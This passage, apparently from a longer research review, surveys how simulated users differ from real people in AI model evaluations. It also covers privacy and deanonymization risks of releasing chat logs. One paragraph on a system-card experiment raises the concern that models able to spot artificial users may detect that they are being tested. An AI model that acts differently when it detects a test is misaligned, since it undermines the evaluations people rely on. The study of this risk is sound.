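Removing names doesn't make people anonymous. Zhao and colleagues scrambled users' internet addresses before release, but acknowledge that researchers could still use them, along with browser details, to link one person's conversations. Pham and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knew who had written some earlier chats could link later ones by their text alone. At a setting that wrongly matched 10% of unknown users, the attacker could correctly link at least one later chat for up to about 10% of known WildChat users and 50–75% of known SWE-chat users, though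 the SWE-chat group had only about 30 people.

Language models can sometimes identify a stranger from their text, though this is harder than linking two chats. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identified users of the discussion site Hacker News from pseudonymous profiles. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined 1,250 anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published and verified 43 matches with people or their public work. Those interviews contain long descriptions of people's jobs. A forty-message session may also reveal enough to identify the user, though a one-line request for a jacket description reveals much less.

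Heavier editing would remove much of the messy input from a test set and give the people who wrote it little protection. Pham and colleagues tested one tool that removes emoji, unusual capitals and catchphrases, and another that rewrites prompts in a formal style. Neither made much difference to how many people the attacker could identify.

The conversations could also stay with the developer, as in the Stanford study of Claude's users. Outsiders could decide how to sample them and what counts as messy, and the developer could replay them and report the failure rate for each group.

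## Can simulated users reproduce the mess?

Simulated users reproduce messy input only partly. A language model can imitate typos and short messages, especially after training on real conversations, but most simulators in current tests are politer, wordier and more forthcoming than people. Assistants therefore usually score higher with simulated users than with real ones, although they score lower with some simulators.

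Testers need simulators because a recorded message, like the shop owner's "try again", may not fit a new model's reply. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives a programming example, in which a user's complaint that a coding agent committed a change too early is useless if the new agent waited. Real people could respond sensibly to each new model, but *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points out that conversations with people are expensive to collect and hard to reproduce. A forty-message session would take each person hours, and testers would have to repeat it for every model.

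### Telling imitations from real messages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of how well models imitate users. The researchers took internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and generated a description of each user and a summary of each user message. A model expanded the summaries back into full messages, using the description and the assistant's preceding replies. A judge model then compared the real transcript with the imitation and estimated which one contained the human's messages. Each of four Claude models served as both writer and judge.

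The more capable models were better at spotting imitated user messages, and this ability improved faster than their ability to write convincing ones. Real users' messages were shorter overall and tended to have long, specific file paths, natural typos and commands without explanation. Mythos Preview made better use of these features when it wrote as a user. Claude Haiku 4.5 often mistook them for signs of AI writing.

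Each model judged only its own imitations, so the test doesn't show whether an older model would detect Mythos Preview's. The judges also had the real transcript for comparison, which a model in an ordinary test would not. The trend is still a concern, because a model that can identify an artificial user may also detect that it is being tested. The writers' task was also easier than full simulation, because the summaries already determined what each message was about.

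People seem to have trouble telling simulated users from real ones, but a simulator can sound human and still be a poor test. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They picked the simulated user as the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, which is not reliably different from guessing. Kim and colleagues explain that the simulator works from a script of the real user's recorded messages and mainly chooses when to send each one. It has little to send when an agent does something new. When Kim and colleagues tested it with other agents, 96% of its sessions had at least one turn in which it let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in.

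Kim and colleagues built a more flexible simulator, which extracts from a recorded session what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what prompted each request. Sixteen people who use coding agents then read messages from simulated versions of themselves. They marked 49% of the messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Five of the sixteen found their simulated selves too formal or wordy.

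### Models trained to play users

Post-training teaches assistants to write clear, complete and helpful text, and they tend to keep writing that way when told to play a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* instead trained models to predict the user's side of 343,951 WildChat conversations, each paired with a short summary of what the user was trying to do. From the summary and the conversation so far, the model learned to write the user's next message or end the conversation. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from a tuned assistant.

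An AI-text detector gave real users' opening messages an average score of 90%, where 100% means certainly human. Messages from the larger trained model, UserLM-8b, scored 80%, and those from GPT-4o scored 3%, even though it was instructed to be brief and make occasional typos.

The researchers then tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks with different simulated users. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They conclude that testing with more realistic simulated users reveals weaknesses that are missed with cooperative ones.

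No real people did these tasks, so we can't tell which simulator's score is closer to what real users would produce. UserLM-8b revealed about 76% of the information in the tasks, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. It also invented demands more often, such as forbidding Python's built-in "min" and "max" functions. Missing facts can make a problem unsolvable, and an assistant that obeys an invented demand might fail a test written for the original task. Real users also leave things out and add demands, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do so as often as UserLM-8b.

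The recommended settings for UserLM-8b also rule out some kinds of messy input. They reject any message that is under 3 words, over 25 words, or identical to an earlier one, and make the model generate another. Liu and colleagues used these settings in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. A user simulated this way can't paste in a supplier's web page, send "hi" a hundred times, or type "try again".

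Liu and colleagues compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations, and UserLM-8b came closest overall. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation and UserLM-8b wrote 90, while the prompted simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102. The prompted simulators also gave much more praise than real users. The comparison somewhat favours UserLM-8b because some of the real conversations came from WildChat, the source of UserLM-8b's training data.

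A simulator can also be useful for training an assistant, even if its conversations aren't fully realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators, then had 283 people compare the assistants. The copy trained with a prompted simulator beat the original assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator tuned on WildChat beat it 58% of the time. In a separate automated test, the second copy's advantage over the first was largest in creative writing, with no clear difference in mathematics or coding.

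### The same tasks with real people

The largest direct comparison is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also had 31 simulators play the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

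The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's messages. Polite phrases appeared in 49% of GPT-4o's messages and 15% of people's. In one task, a person answered a request for a name and ZIP code with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three turns.

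Simulators can also rate agents too highly. GPT-5.1's overall scores were higher than people's by 18% of the rating scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

The agent did worse, however, with the four simulators that developers had tuned to resemble people, including UserLM-8b, than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and it gave almost twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did. This is another reason to be cautious about the 57.4% score.

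The people in this study acted out written instructions, and a judge model removed conversations in which they did this poorly. That filter may have removed some of the messiest conversations, so real customers could differ from simulators even more than these participants did.

Telling a simulator to be messier doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages with polite phrases fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

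Phan and colleagues report an even larger gap on τ-bench. Their agent, GPT-5.5, succeeded 82–84% of the time with three frontier models as simulated users, compared with 63.6% with people. With simulators trained for the role, its success rates were within about 10 points of the human figure. However, Zhou and colleagues also measured 63.6% with people, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the two figures are the same measurement, part of the gap may come from GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

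In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users can both underestimate and overestimate an agent's success with real people. They chose 18 τ-bench shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then tried the tasks with the same agent. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had failed all five times with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, its success rate with US participants was only 39.0%.

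Chance may explain some of the first result, since tasks chosen because they had failed five times in a row would probably go somewhat better on another attempt, even with the same simulator. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%, though each level had only three tasks.

The agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the user raised the same agent's rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. With human users, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with US speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were further from the second group's. This comparison concerns dialect rather than messy input, but it shows that one simulated user can't represent everyone.

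### Three ways to produce messy input

Testers can add typos with a program, prompt an assistant to play a user, or train a model on real users' messages. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators often behave more like people than prompted ones do, but are harder to steer and to adapt to new kinds of user. Testers can also use programs that run whole conversations by fixed rules, but *MUSE* (2026) notes that writing those rules takes a lot of work.

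| Method | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based noise, such as MulTypo | Good for light typing slips, but can't react to a reply | Very high, since the tester sets the kind and number of errors | Very low |
| Prompted simulator | Reacts to replies, but is usually too polite, wordy and forthcoming | High for the task, less reliable for style | A model call for every message, but no human data needed |
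| Simulator trained on real logs | Often closest in wording and feedback, but small ones can confuse roles or omit details | Lower, and harder to adapt to new users | Needs many real conversations and training (227 hours on four graphics processors for UserLM-8b) |

Testers can combine these methods. For example, a prompted simulator could write each message, and a typo program could then misspell words at a rate taken from real logs. This would control the typos better than prompting the simulator to make them, but it wouldn't make the simulator any less forthcoming.

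### What unrealistic users are good for

Simulated users let testers change one thing at a time, which makes them useful even when they aren't fully realistic. Yang and colleagues did this with their six kinds of difficult user, and Soligo and colleagues did it by replacing rejections with neutral messages.

Simulators can also produce situations that are too rare to study in logs. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains five rejections in a row, and a model gives a seriously bad reply in 30% of simulated conversations like this. The expected rate in use is then 0.0001 × 0.3, or three per 100,000 conversations. The one-in-10,000 frequency has to come from real logs, and the estimate assumes that the model responds to real and simulated rejections in the same way.

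An easy simulated user may help some models more than others, which would make comparisons between them unfair. Kim and colleagues found evidence of this when they replayed 58 coding tasks with five models. When the user's opening request was detailed, GPT-6 Sol ranked first and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third. When it was brief, the two swapped places. These rankings are uncertain because each model did each task only once. If they hold up, a simulated user that states everything at the start could make the wrong model look best for people who write short, incomplete requests.

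Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each subject area to check whether the models still rank in the same order. To find out how models handle messy input, testers would also need to let those people write as they normally do, and keep participants who type badly or leave things out.
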